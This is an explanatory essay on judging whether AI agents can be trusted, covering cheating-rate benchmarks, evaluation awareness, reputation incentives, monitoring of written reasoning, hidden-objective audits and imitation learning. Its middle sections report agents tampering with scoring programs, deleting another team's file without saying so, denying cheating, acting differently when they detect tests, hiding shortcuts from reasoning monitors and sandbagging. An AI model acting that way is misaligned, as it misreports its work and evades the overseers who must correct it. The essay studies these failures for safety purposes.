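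Economists usually divide credit with the Shapley value, which averages how much a group gains when someone joins it. This requires scores for groups of different sizes, which aren't always available. For example, nobody knows how a football team would do with twelve players. The Exchange Value compares only groups of the same size, and it ranks agents in the same order as the Shapley value whenever an observer can calculate both.

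Franzmeyer and colleagues trained programs to copy everyone, only the groups with high scores, or only the agents with high Exchange Values. The table shows the programs' average scores in the strategy game StarCraft and in a two-player cooking game. "Saboteurs" means that a quarter of the cooks in the data worked against their partners.

| Test | Copy everyone | Copy high-scoring groups | Copy high-value agents |
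|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, team of 3 | 13.1 | 16.6 | 20.3 |
| StarCraft, team of 5 | 12.1 | 15.4 | 17.4 |
| StarCraft, team of 6 | 8.6 | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| Small kitchen, saboteurs | 40.8 | 64.8 | 104.2 |
| Ring-shaped kitchen, saboteurs | 10.4 | 14.6 | 12.4 |
| Small kitchen, human players | 153.3 | 163.3 | 170.9 |
| Ring-shaped kitchen, human players | 104.9 | 102.2 | 114.9 |

Copying high-value agents did best in all but one of these tests, though some of the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. It helped most in the small kitchen with saboteurs, where a good partner could hide a bad one.

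Substitution fails when two agents always work together, because no comparison can separate their contributions. It also fails when the data are anonymous and every agent appears only once, as with the human players. To handle the human data, Franzmeyer and colleagues grouped players who behaved alike and assumed that they contributed alike. An Exchange Value also reflects the weights in the team's score. If the restaurant's score counts only speed, a cook who stops to throw away spoiled fish will look like a burden on the team.

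### When refusing to help a cheat looks like cheating

A single moral score can penalize someone for doing the right thing. Biologists have studied such scores since 1998, when Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund asked whether a public score could sustain cooperation among people who rarely meet twice. In their model, a donor can give up a little to provide someone else with a larger benefit. Each person has an image score between −5 and 5, which rises by one when they help and falls by one when they refuse (Saavedra, Smith and Reed-Tsochas, 2013, *Imitative Trust versus Indirect Reciprocity*). Each donor has a threshold and helps anyone whose score meets it, and strategies with higher payoffs spread through the population. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, cooperation often evolved.

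The score doesn't record whom a donor refused. Suppose Mira refuses to help Joss, who has never helped anyone. Her score falls by one, just as his does when he refuses an honest person. The next donor sees only Mira's score and may refuse to help her.

A simplified version shows how far this can spread. Let 10% of a population be cheats who never help. Everyone else helps a person only if that person's last action was to help, and everyone acts as a donor once per round. Let *g* be the share of honest people whose last action was to help. An honest donor helps only after meeting another honest person with a good record, so

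g in the next round = 0.9 × g

If every honest person starts with a good record, only 35% still have one after ten rounds and 12% after twenty. Cheats remain only 10% of the population, and most of the damage comes from honest people punishing each other for having punished cheats.

The economist Robert Sugden had already described a better rule in 1986, which he called standing. A person loses good standing only by refusing someone who is in good standing. Mira may therefore refuse Joss without penalty. In the simplified population, every honest person then stays in good standing, and only the cheats go without help. In 2001, Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein found in simulations that standing did better than image scoring.

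Standing requires more information, however. To judge Mira, an observer must know whom she refused and that person's standing at the time, which depends on whom that person had refused, and so on. People may not keep track of all this. In a 2001 experiment, Manfred Milinski and colleagues secretly planted a player who never gave money to anyone. Those who refused this player later received less help themselves, which fits image scoring better than standing.

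The rule also depends on everyone agreeing about everyone else's standing. Suppose Mira, but not Noor, saw Joss refuse an honest person. When Mira refuses Joss, Noor thinks Mira has refused someone in good standing and lowers her opinion of Mira. Noor may then refuse Mira in front of a third person who thinks well of Mira, which spreads the disagreement. In 2018, Christian Hilbe and colleagues studied eight rules that sustain cooperation when reputations are public. Most of these rules did badly when opinions were private and there were occasional mistakes.

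Simpler rules work better when people disagree about reputations. Yuma Fujimoto and Hisashi Ohtsuki showed in 2023 that cooperation can be stable with private opinions under "simple standing", in which helping anyone earns a good reputation, but never under "stern judging", which also condemns people for helping cheats. Disagreements can fade under simple standing because observers who disagree about Joss still agree that Mira did well to help him. Under stern judging, they disagree about Mira too. In 2024, Sebastián Michel-Mata and colleagues found that cooperation also survives if people judge someone on two actions and forgive one bad one.

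An observer who can't find out how someone has behaved may copy other people's trust instead. Saavedra and colleagues gave each person in their simulations another score for how often others had helped them. When donors used only this score, cooperation disappeared, because people could be popular without ever helping anyone. But more than half of all interactions remained cooperative until donors were using it about 80% of the time. When reputations were often unavailable, using this score also worked better than helping at random.

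The problem of Mira's refusal arises with AI agents too. If a score counts only completed tasks, an agent that refuses to help with a fraud gets the same mark as one that gives up too easily. To tell them apart, the observer has to know what the agent refused.

### What a cheating rate tells a user

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests on AI models. One measure is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the task and reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it.

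OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. A user who knew only these rates would have good reason to prefer Astra to Grok.

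Smaller gaps between cheating rates are less informative. The uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and its upper end almost reaches Neon's rate. Even the model with the lowest rate still needs checking. If Astra has a 0.8% chance of cheating on each task, independent of the others, the chance that it cheats at least once in 100 tasks is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%.

An average over 25 scenarios also hides how the cheating is distributed. A rate of 8.0% could mean that a model cheats 8% of the time in every scenario. It could also mean that it always cheats in two scenarios and never in the other 23. The user's own rate is

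sum over scenarios of (share of the user's work like this scenario) × (cheating rate in it)

so a model of the second kind would be perfectly reliable for some users and would cheat others every time.

This is another weighted sum of numbers that can't be negative, so the bound from the advisers applies. If the user's work gives each scenario between half and twice the weight that Gray Swan does, *C*/*c* is 4. If we take the measured rates as exact, Astra would cheat this user less than Neon would, because Neon's rate is ten times Astra's. Neon's rate is only about twice that of Opus 5.5, so the order of those two could reverse. Gray Swan also publishes results for each environment, so a user can look up the ones closest to their own work.

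Cheating rates also depend on instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises. Without any warning, the models cheated 33.0% of the time. With a detailed list of forbidden behaviour and a threat of automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%, though four models cheated more. The models that kept cheating also relied less on searching the web for solutions and more on probing the testing system. The choice of tasks matters too. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes tests by the evaluator METR in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one set of tasks. On another benchmark, *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, none of the 13 models cheated in more than 13.9% of cases. A cheating rate therefore describes how a model behaves on particular tasks under particular instructions, rather than a fixed trait of the model.

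Gray Swan's rate also counts each run as either a cheat or not, so a harmless shortcut counts as much as a deleted file, and it doesn't show whether an agent would admit what it did. The UK's AI Security Institute checked this separately when it tested five leading models on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most denied it when asked, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Many users would rather have an agent that sometimes cheats and says so than one that cheats half as often and hides it.

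Cheating is only one way agents fail people. Reward Hacking in the Wild, a website that collects complaints about AI agents, lists 3,607 incidents. An AI classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and 6.0% as reward hacking, the technical name for such cheating. Nobody has verified the complaints, and users are more likely to notice an agent that does too much than one that quietly fakes a result, so the true share of cheating may be higher. Still, a user who chose a model by its cheating rate would ignore most of what people complain about. Models that do well on one measure can also do badly on another. Faisal notes, for example, that Google's newest models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's tests of hidden malicious instructions.

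### Whether a good score is a reason to defer

If an agent's score is accurate and uses exactly the observer's weights, the observer has good reason to rely on the agent to behave well by their shared standards. But should the observer also accept the agent's answers to moral questions, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat?

Anyone can check a weather forecaster by waiting to see whether it rains. Michael Cholbi argued in "Moral Expertise and the Credentials Problem" (2007) that people who aren't moral experts have no comparable way to recognise someone who is. Sarah McGrath made the related point in "Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism" (2011) that we can't check a person's moral judgements against the facts without using moral judgement ourselves. A score doesn't avoid this problem, because someone had to decide which conduct deserves a high mark. People don't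 need special expertise to agree that an agent shouldn't delete another team's file and hide the deletion. But a low rate of such behaviour shows that the agent follows a rule everyone already accepts, which is only weak evidence that it knows the answer to a question on which people disagree.

A defender of deference might suggest testing a supposed expert on moral questions whose answers we are sure of, then trusting them on the hard ones. Bayes' rule shows why this is difficult. Suppose an expert answers 99% of easy questions correctly and an ordinary person 97%. Fifty correct answers in a row then multiply the odds that someone is an expert by (0.99/0.97)⁵⁰, or about 2.8. If experts get 80% of hard questions right and ordinary people 60%, four correct answers would multiply the odds by 3.2. Hard questions are much better evidence, but the observer can't mark the answers to them.

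The observer can also check whether someone knows the relevant facts, has nothing to gain from the answer and applies the same principle to friends and strangers. Such a person is less likely to make certain mistakes, so these checks help to rule out bad advisers, but someone who passes them all can still have the wrong principles.

Being persuasive is a poorer sign. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated moral advice from the language model GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than advice from the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". This shows that people found the model's advice convincing, but Cholbi argues that non-experts can't tell convincing advice from correct advice.

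In "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009), Alison Hills raised a different objection, which applies even when the observer knows the adviser is right. In her example, Eleanor enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know it is wrong, but Eleanor doesn't understand why. She can't explain the reasons in her own words or work out what they imply for leather or fishing. Hills thinks this understanding matters because a good person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and Eleanor can't do that without knowing the reasons.

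Defenders of deference reply that understanding isn't always available. In "Second-Hand Moral Knowledge" (1999), Karen Jones gave the example of Peter, who is bad at noticing sexism and racism but shares a house with women who are good at it. When they object to a prospective housemate, he should believe them even though he can't see the problem himself. Paulina Sliwa argued in "In Defense of Moral Testimony" (2012) that people often ask for moral advice because they want to do what is right and suspect their own judgement is biased. That is a good motive, and it is hard to see why acting on the advice should count against them.

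David Enoch argues in "A Defense of Moral Deference" (2014) that someone who ignores a more reliable adviser in order to reach their own understanding increases the risk of wronging the people their decision affects. Imposing this risk on others for the sake of one's own moral development seems self-indulgent.

Enoch's argument depends on identifying the reliable adviser, which is what Cholbi and McGrath doubt we can do. Suppose a person judges correctly 70% of the time on a certain kind of question. A real expert would be right 90% of the time, and an impostor 50%. If *q* is the probability that the adviser is a real expert, deferring is more reliable when

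0.9q + 0.5(1 − q) > 0.7

which means that *q* must be above one half. Peter can easily be that confident, because he has often missed things that his housemates noticed and that he could later see for himself. A user who knows only that an AI system has a low cheating rate has much less reason to be.

Hills's objection is easier to answer when there is time to talk. Eleanor could stop eating meat on her friend's word and then ask for the reasons. If she can follow them, she gains the understanding that Hills cares about and can judge her friend's reasoning as well as the conclusion. A score can't give her that understanding or show her the reasoning, although an agent's clever explanation may still mislead her.

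## Whether good conduct carries over to unobserved situations

A low cheating rate measures how an AI agent behaved in tests, but users rely on the agent for work that nobody will check. Defenders of track records expect good conduct to carry over, at least to similar cases. Critics reply that an agent with bad motives may behave as well as one with good motives while someone is watching.

Suppose an agent with good motives passes every test, while an agent with bad motives passes each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others. An observer begins with even odds. After fifty passes, the likelihood ratio in favour of good motives is

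1 / 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 194

so the probability of good motives is 194/195, or about 99.5%. But a badly motivated agent that recognises tests might pass all of them. Each pass then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and fifty passes leave the odds exactly where they were.

Many agents would fall in between. The table assumes that a badly motivated agent passes every test it recognises and 90% of the others.

| Share of tests a bad agent recognises | Chance that it passes each test | Probability of good motives after 50 passes | Passes needed to match 50 unrecognised tests |
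|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 99.5% | 50 |
| Half | 95% | 93% | about 103 |
| 90% | 99% | 62% | about 524 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 51% | about 5,265 |
| All | 100% | 50% | No number is enough |

An observer rarely knows which row applies. Suppose they start with a 50% probability of good motives, 45% of a bad agent that recognises no tests and 5% of a bad agent that recognises every test. Fifty passes almost rule out the agent that recognises no tests. The probability of good motives rises to about 90.5%, and that of the agent that recognises every test rises to 9%. More tests can't raise the probability of good motives above 50/55, or about 91%. That limit depends entirely on how likely the observer initially thought the test-recognising agent was.

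### Signs of a test

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. The software checked, among other things, the position of the steering wheel, which a driver on the road keeps turning. The cars ran their full pollution controls only during tests, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

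An agent has evaluation awareness if its behaviour depends on signs of a test, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone. Similarly, a learner driver who has only parked between cones may park badly without them.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, works out what such an agent's test results can show. An evaluation regime, *E*, is a testing procedure. It can produce only a finite set of histories, *H*ᴱ, where a history is a sequence of inputs and replies. An alignment hypothesis, θ, specifies how the agent would act after any history, including those that no test produces. The agent may also see a signal, *z*, that correlates with testing, such as the wording of its instructions. Each hypothesis therefore gives a policy

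π(a given h, z)

which is the probability of action *a* after history *h* and signal *z*. Two different alignment hypotheses are normatively indistinguishable under *E* if they give the same probability to every set of results that the evaluator could see.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator sees only histories in *H*ᴱ, that the agent's policy may depend on *z*, and that at least two hypotheses agree throughout *H*ᴱ but differ elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test using *E* can tell those two hypotheses apart. To prove this, Santos-Grueiro writes the probability of a test history as a product of the evaluator's probabilities for each input and the agent's probabilities for each reply, averaged over the signals that occur in tests. Every term is the same under both hypotheses, so every test history has the same probability under both, and the likelihood ratio is always 1.

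The proof is short because the third assumption nearly states the conclusion. It would work even for an agent that ignored *z*, since any finite set of tests leaves some situations out. Evaluation awareness matters because it makes untested situations systematically different from tested ones. Testing more ordinary cases usually gives better evidence about the rest if the agent ignores signs of testing, but many more tests with the same sign may add nothing if the agent responds to that sign.

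In one of Santos-Grueiro's simulations, an agent has to cross a grid that contains lava and a bridge. The bridge always has guardrails in the tests, but only half the time in use. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while another takes a risky shortcut when there are few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. Santos-Grueiro also built a small language model that behaved differently when it appeared to be in a test, which confirms that such agents can exist.

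Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about inferring an agent's values when the observer already knows its whole policy. Here the observer doesn't know the policy, so the problem also affects someone who only wants to predict what the agent will do.

But Santos-Grueiro denies that the theorem is a universal impossibility result or that it makes tests uninformative. Tests can still expose an agent that fails them, and they can put an upper bound on how often an agent is likely to misbehave in the conditions they cover. The theorem doesn't show that any particular agent is hiding something. It also doesn't establish how probable the rival hypothesis is, so an observer with good independent reasons to think it very unlikely can still rely on the agent.

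The paper also shows how better tests could help. Suppose a case is equally likely to be a test or real use, and let *I* be the information that everything the agent sees carries about which it is, measured in nats (units based on natural logarithms). For any kind of action, the difference between its probability in tests and its probability in use is then

at most √(2 × I)

A clue that is right 55% of the time carries about 0.005 nats of information, which limits the difference in misbehavior between tests and real cases to about 10 percentage points. That limit is reassuring for minor faults, but an agent that never misbehaved in tests could still misbehave in a tenth of real cases. The limit falls to one in a thousand only if the clue is right no more than 50.05% of the time. The agent also sees the task itself, so it may easily recognize a test built around a strange task, however natural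 the wording.

### When honesty pays

An observer who can't establish an agent's motives may still have reason to rely on it, because bad conduct would cost the agent too much. A customer needn't know whether a pharmacist is kind if selling fake pills would close the shop. Let *g* be what an agent gains by cheating once, *d* the chance that customers find out, and *F* the value of the future business it would then lose. Honesty pays when

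g < d × F

A pharmacist who could gain £1,000 by cheating, with a 10% chance of discovery, has reason to stay honest if the future business at risk is worth more than £10,000.

This reasoning has a problem if everyone knows when the business will end. A selfish agent would cheat its last customer, who foresees this and stays away. The agent then has no future business to protect when it serves the second-last customer, so that customer stays away too, and the same argument applies to each earlier customer, back to the first.

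David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed in "Reputation and Imperfect Information" (1982) that a small doubt about an agent's motives can give it a reason to act as if it had motives it lacks. In their model, a chain of shops faces a series of possible rivals. A price war costs the chain more than sharing the market, but rivals think there is a small chance that it prefers to fight. A chain that would rather share the market will still fight early rivals, so that later ones keep thinking it may prefer to fight.

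The same reasoning applies to trust. Suppose each client of a financial adviser gains 1 from honest advice and loses 4 from dishonest advice. As in the copying example, a client should trust the adviser only if the chance of honest advice is at least 80%. Let *p* be the probability that the adviser is honest by nature and not just selfish, and suppose everyone hears about any cheating.

With one client left, a selfish adviser will cheat, so *p* must be at least 80%. Suppose two clients are left and *p* is lower. If a selfish adviser always advised the first of them honestly, honest advice would be no evidence of honesty, and the last client would stay away. If it always cheated the first, a single piece of honest advice would prove its honesty, and it would do better to give that advice. The stable outcome is that it advises honestly just often enough for honest advice to raise *p* to 80%.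 Bayes' rule then gives

p / (chance of honest advice) = 0.8

so the chance of honest advice is *p*/0.8. This reaches the 80% that the first client needs when *p* is 0.8², or 64%. Repeating the argument for *n* remaining clients gives 0.8ⁿ.

| Clients left | Probability of natural honesty that a client needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 20 | 1.2% |

Even if the chance *p* that an adviser is honest by nature is only 5%, a selfish adviser with twenty clients left will certainly be honest with the first six. Those clients are right to trust it, but their good experience is no evidence about its motives. A selfish adviser may start to cheat with the seventh client, and it will certainly cheat the last one if that client still trusts it.

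So an observer can trust an agent because of its incentives, without a full account of its values. The observer must still assume that the agent cares about its future business, and must know roughly how long that business will last. An adviser who has secretly decided to retire next month is near the top of the table, while clients may think the adviser is near the bottom. A single fraud large enough to outweigh all future business would have the same effect as retirement.

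### When nobody checks the checker

Incentives also depend on detection. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) applies this point to training AI agents. Developers reward an agent for completing tasks and penalise it when an imperfect monitor detects that it has broken a safety rule.

Suppose an agent gains 10 points for completing a task and loses 20 if it is caught breaking the rules. It completes 60% of tasks if it follows the rules and 90% if it breaks them. Following the rules averages 6 points per task, and breaking them averages 9 − 20*d*, where *d* is the chance of detection. Breaking the rules scores higher whenever *d* is below 15%. If developers raise *d* from 10% to 20%, following the rules scores higher until the agent learns to halve its chance of detection, which returns *d* to 10%.

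Baum concludes that more training can make an agent less safe, because it also improves the agent's ability to evade the monitor. Separate training in good behaviour may not fix this, since an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart may learn to follow the rules in only one of them. This analysis of incentives shows what training can favour, not how often that happens. It also shows why a clean record under an imperfect monitor is ambiguous, because an agent could get one either by following the rules or by learning to hide its violations.

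Those who check others' conduct may have bad motives too. *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?* (Strulovici, 2020) gives the example of an athlete who provides two blood samples. If one agency finds a banned substance in the first, another agency tests the second. That test uses up the remaining blood, so nobody can contradict the second agency. If it would benefit from convicting or clearing the athlete, it can report whatever suits it. If it has nothing to gain either way, it has no reason to pay for the test.

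The first agency knows that the second report won't depend on what is in the blood, so no reward for agreeing with that report can give it a reason to be honest. Strulovici proves that the same problem arises with a thousand samples, as long as each can be used only once and all the agencies are indifferent to the truth. Whatever the rewards, no agency produces an informative report, because the prospect of running out of samples removes every agency's reason to use them.

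Truthful reporting then depends on believing that someone later will care about the truth. Suppose the first agency thinks there is a chance *e* that the second will report honestly, and that otherwise it is equally likely to report either result. A bonus *B* for matching reports then pays *e* × *B* more on average for the truth than for a lie. If a lie brings in £1,000 and *e* is 1%, the bonus must be above £100,000, and if *e* is zero, no bonus is large enough.

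The problem doesn't arise when evidence can be checked again and again. People can check a mathematical proof as often as they like, so a scheme that rewards reports when later checks confirm them can keep even selfish reporters honest. Tests of a saved AI model are somewhat similar, because anyone with access to the model can rerun them. The record of what an agent did in one real incident is more like the blood sample, especially if the agent can delete it.

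### Reading an agent's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it. If a model writes that it will tamper with a test, the monitor learns something the finished work might not show. Passing a test without writing anything suspicious is better evidence of good motives than passing alone, if a badly motivated model would probably have written something suspicious.

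Training can remove that advantage. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that the penalty affected the reasoning by accident. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

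Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that shortcuts were becoming less common. If the signs in the solutions roughly track the number of shortcuts, unmentioned ones became about four times as common (0.364 × 1.26 / 0.112 = 4.1). In a comparable run after developers hid the reasoning from the scoring program, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty itself probably taught the model to stop mentioning them. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

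Developers who avoid this mistake may still find written reasoning less useful as models improve, because a model is harder to catch if it can carry out a plan without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has also reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

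### Audits and evidence from inside a model

Researchers can also examine a model's training data and internal activity. They can test whether this works by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking auditors to find it.

In "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed would score well with the programs that developers use to rate answers, including where those programs make mistakes. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified it. Those three could examine the model's internals and training data as well as its behaviour, while the fourth could only send it prompts and read its answers. One model and four teams are too few to show which kind of access made the difference, but the result is encouraging for auditors with plenty of access.

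Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tried this on a larger scale in *AuditBench*, with 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and had been trained not to admit it. An AI investigator examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. The most effective extra tool, which used a second AI system to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for inspecting internal activity helped with some models, but none did as well overall as the best prompting tools.

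Success also depended on how the researchers created the hidden behaviour. The best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had been trained on documents about themselves. The improvement largely disappeared for models trained on demonstrations and more strongly trained not to confess.

These rates determine how reassuring a clean audit is. If auditors never raise a false alarm and find 58% of hidden objectives, a good model is 2.4 times (1/0.42) as likely to pass as one with a hidden objective. A clean audit then raises a 50% prior probability that the model is good to 70%. With a detection rate of 86.6%, it would raise it to 88%. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model doesn't know which rate applies, because that depends on how the model acquired its hidden objective, if it has one.

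Investigators also sometimes flag models that are hiding nothing. Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark can't measure how often this happens, because every model in it was hiding something. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors tried to identify which of five models were concealing their abilities. They classified only one correctly at first, and two after gaining more access.

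Internal evidence is most useful if it can reveal what the agent thinks is going on. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it works, into ordinary text. One language model writes a description of an activation, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction accurate, so the description has to carry information about the original numbers.

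In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used this method to find cases where the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so. An observer who saw only its behaviour and written reasoning would have counted these as ordinary passes. But the method's training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, and a plausible description may be wrong, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

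By December 2026, Anthropic was basing monitors of deployed models on tools that turn internal activity into text. Lindsey reports that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A user shouldn't rely on an agent for dangerous work just because such a monitor found nothing, although a finding gives the agent's developers a good reason to investigate.

An agent's training history can also change the probabilities an observer starts with before any test. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. If developers could show that training had never favoured hiding violations from a monitor, an observer could reasonably start with a probability below 5% that the agent is bad and recognises every test. That would raise the 91% ceiling, which passing more tests cannot do.

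### Settling the matter for one agent

For common kinds of misconduct, the best evidence comes from reviewing a random sample of the agent's real work, chosen after the work is finished. The agent can't tell which cases will be reviewed while it works, because none have been chosen yet. If reviewers find no misconduct in 300 cases, the 95% upper bound on its rate in real use is about 1%. The cystic fibrosis registry has a similar advantage over a day's visit. Staff know when visitors are in the clinic, but the registry includes every patient, so they can't reserve their best care for the patients being measured.

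A sample of an agent's work is good evidence about its future conduct only if reviewers can recognise misconduct and the future work resembles the sample. An agent may behave well because it knows that reviewers will check some of its work. In that case, the sample is good evidence about its conduct while the reviews continue, but not about what it would do after they stop.

Random samples of an agent's behavior usually miss rare temptations. If an agent gets a chance to steal a large sum once in 10,000 cases, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including one. Evaluators therefore have to create such situations deliberately, and the agent may notice that they are artificial. Evaluators can measure this risk by mixing the artificial cases with real ones and training a separate program to tell them apart. If the program succeeds, the agent may be able to as well. Failure is weaker evidence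 that the agent can't, because it may be better at the task than the program.

A reliable way to read the agent's beliefs would provide a more direct check. Evaluators could compare the agent's conduct in tests it mistook for real work with its conduct in tests it recognised. If it misbehaved only when it thought the situation was real, its passes in the other tests would be worthless as evidence. If it behaved equally well in both, and the tests included serious temptations with little apparent risk of detection, neither fear of punishment nor evaluation awareness would easily explain its conduct. Evaluators would first have to validate the method on similar models, some with hidden objectives and some without. Auditors who didn't know which models had hidden objectives would have to identify them correctly using the method.

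## Whether copying an agent reproduces what made it succeed

Copying an agent can fail even when an observer has good reason to rely on it, having established that it is skilled, shares the observer's values and behaves well when nobody is checking. Suppose a cystic fibrosis centre starts antibiotics early because its nurses phone every family each week and can tell an ordinary cold from the start of an infection. Another centre that copied the early prescriptions without the phone calls would give antibiotics to many patients who only had colds.

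### The brake light on the dashboard

The simplest way for a program to learn from an expert is behavioural cloning, in which it learns to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. But a program can predict well for the wrong reason, as de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine explain in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). In their example, two programs learn to drive from the same recordings, but the dashboard is covered in the second program's images. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the first program learns to brake when the light is on. The second has to use the view through the windscreen, and learns to brake for pedestrians.

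Suppose the driver brakes for 20 frames of video and then drives on for 180. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after braking ends, so it predicts 99% of the driver's actions. When the program drives, however, the light comes on only if the program brakes. The light is off when the journey starts, so the program never brakes.

De Haan and colleagues call this causal confusion: the learner mistakes something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause. They produced it in video games by displaying the player's previous move in a corner of the screen. In Pong, the program given this extra number predicted the expert's moves better than one without it, but played worse. In an earlier driving experiment they cite, set in a realistic video game, programs given the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better but averaged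 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for programs without it.

One remedy was to train a network that could work with any subset of its inputs, then find out which subset the expert was using. To find the subset, the program could either try out policies that used different subsets or ask the expert about situations in which those policies chose different actions.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute the diagnosis. If the learner sees everything the expert saw, they argue, a flexible enough program with enough varied examples would learn the right rule. They blame feedback. One mistake takes the learner into a situation that the recordings don't cover, where it is likely to make another. Suppose it makes a mistake with probability ε at each of *T* steps, and that one mistake can spoil every step that follows. There are *T* chances to go wrong,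 each costing up to *T* steps, so the expected number of bad steps can be as high as

T × ε × T = εT²

If the expert also shows the learner how to recover, the number of bad steps can fall to about ε*T*. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, that would be a drop from 10 bad steps to 0.1. However, Spencer and colleagues also found that plain cloning did very well on several standard tests.

Whichever diagnosis is right, the problem has recurred. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists driving programs that learned that a stopped car stays stopped, and robots that tied their actions to the camera angle and ignored their instructions. Each case has needed its own fix, and the general remedy of repeatedly asking the expert takes a lot of the expert's effort.

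Guo and colleagues encountered a version of this problem. When a robot is about to make a mistake, a human operator takes over, and a small add-on program learns the correction, which is the operator's action minus the one the robot had planned. If the add-on receives the planned action as input, it can cancel that action and try to learn the operator's whole action from scratch, which discards what the robot had already learned. Their method therefore hides the planned action from the add-on. With two hours of human data, it raised one robot's success rate at inserting a plug into a socket from 10.0% to 53.3%.

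### When the expert knows more than the imitator

Seeing too much misled the driving program, but an imitator can also go wrong by seeing too little. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) gives an example with two doors. A prize is equally likely to be behind either door. It is worth 2 if it is on the left and 1 if it is on the right, and opening the wrong door earns nothing. The expert knows where the prize is, but the imitator sees only that the expert opens each door half the time.

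| Strategy | Prize on the left | Prize on the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Open each door half the time, as the expert does | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Always open the left door | 2 | 0 | 1 |

So the imitator would do better to ignore the expert and always go left. This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Let *q* be the chance that the prize is on the left, and let *A* and *B* be its value on the left and on the right. Always going left earns *qA* on average, and always going right earns (1 − *q*)*B*. Someone who copies the expert's frequencies goes left with probability *q*, and so earns

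q × qA + (1 − q) × (1 − q)B

which is a weighted average of what the two fixed strategies earn. It can never be more than the better of them. Watching the expert for longer doesn't help, because it only makes the imitator surer of the frequencies. As *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) explains, a naive imitator thinks the expert is choosing at random.

Copying can even be worse than doing nothing. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with four doors. The first always gives 1 point but needs a code, which never changes. Of the other three, one gives 2 points and opening either of the others loses 2, and the good door changes every time. The expert knows which door is good and opens it. The imitator doesn't know, so it opens one of the three at random and loses two thirds of a point on average. It could have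 learned the code by trial and error, but it never tries the first door because the expert never does.

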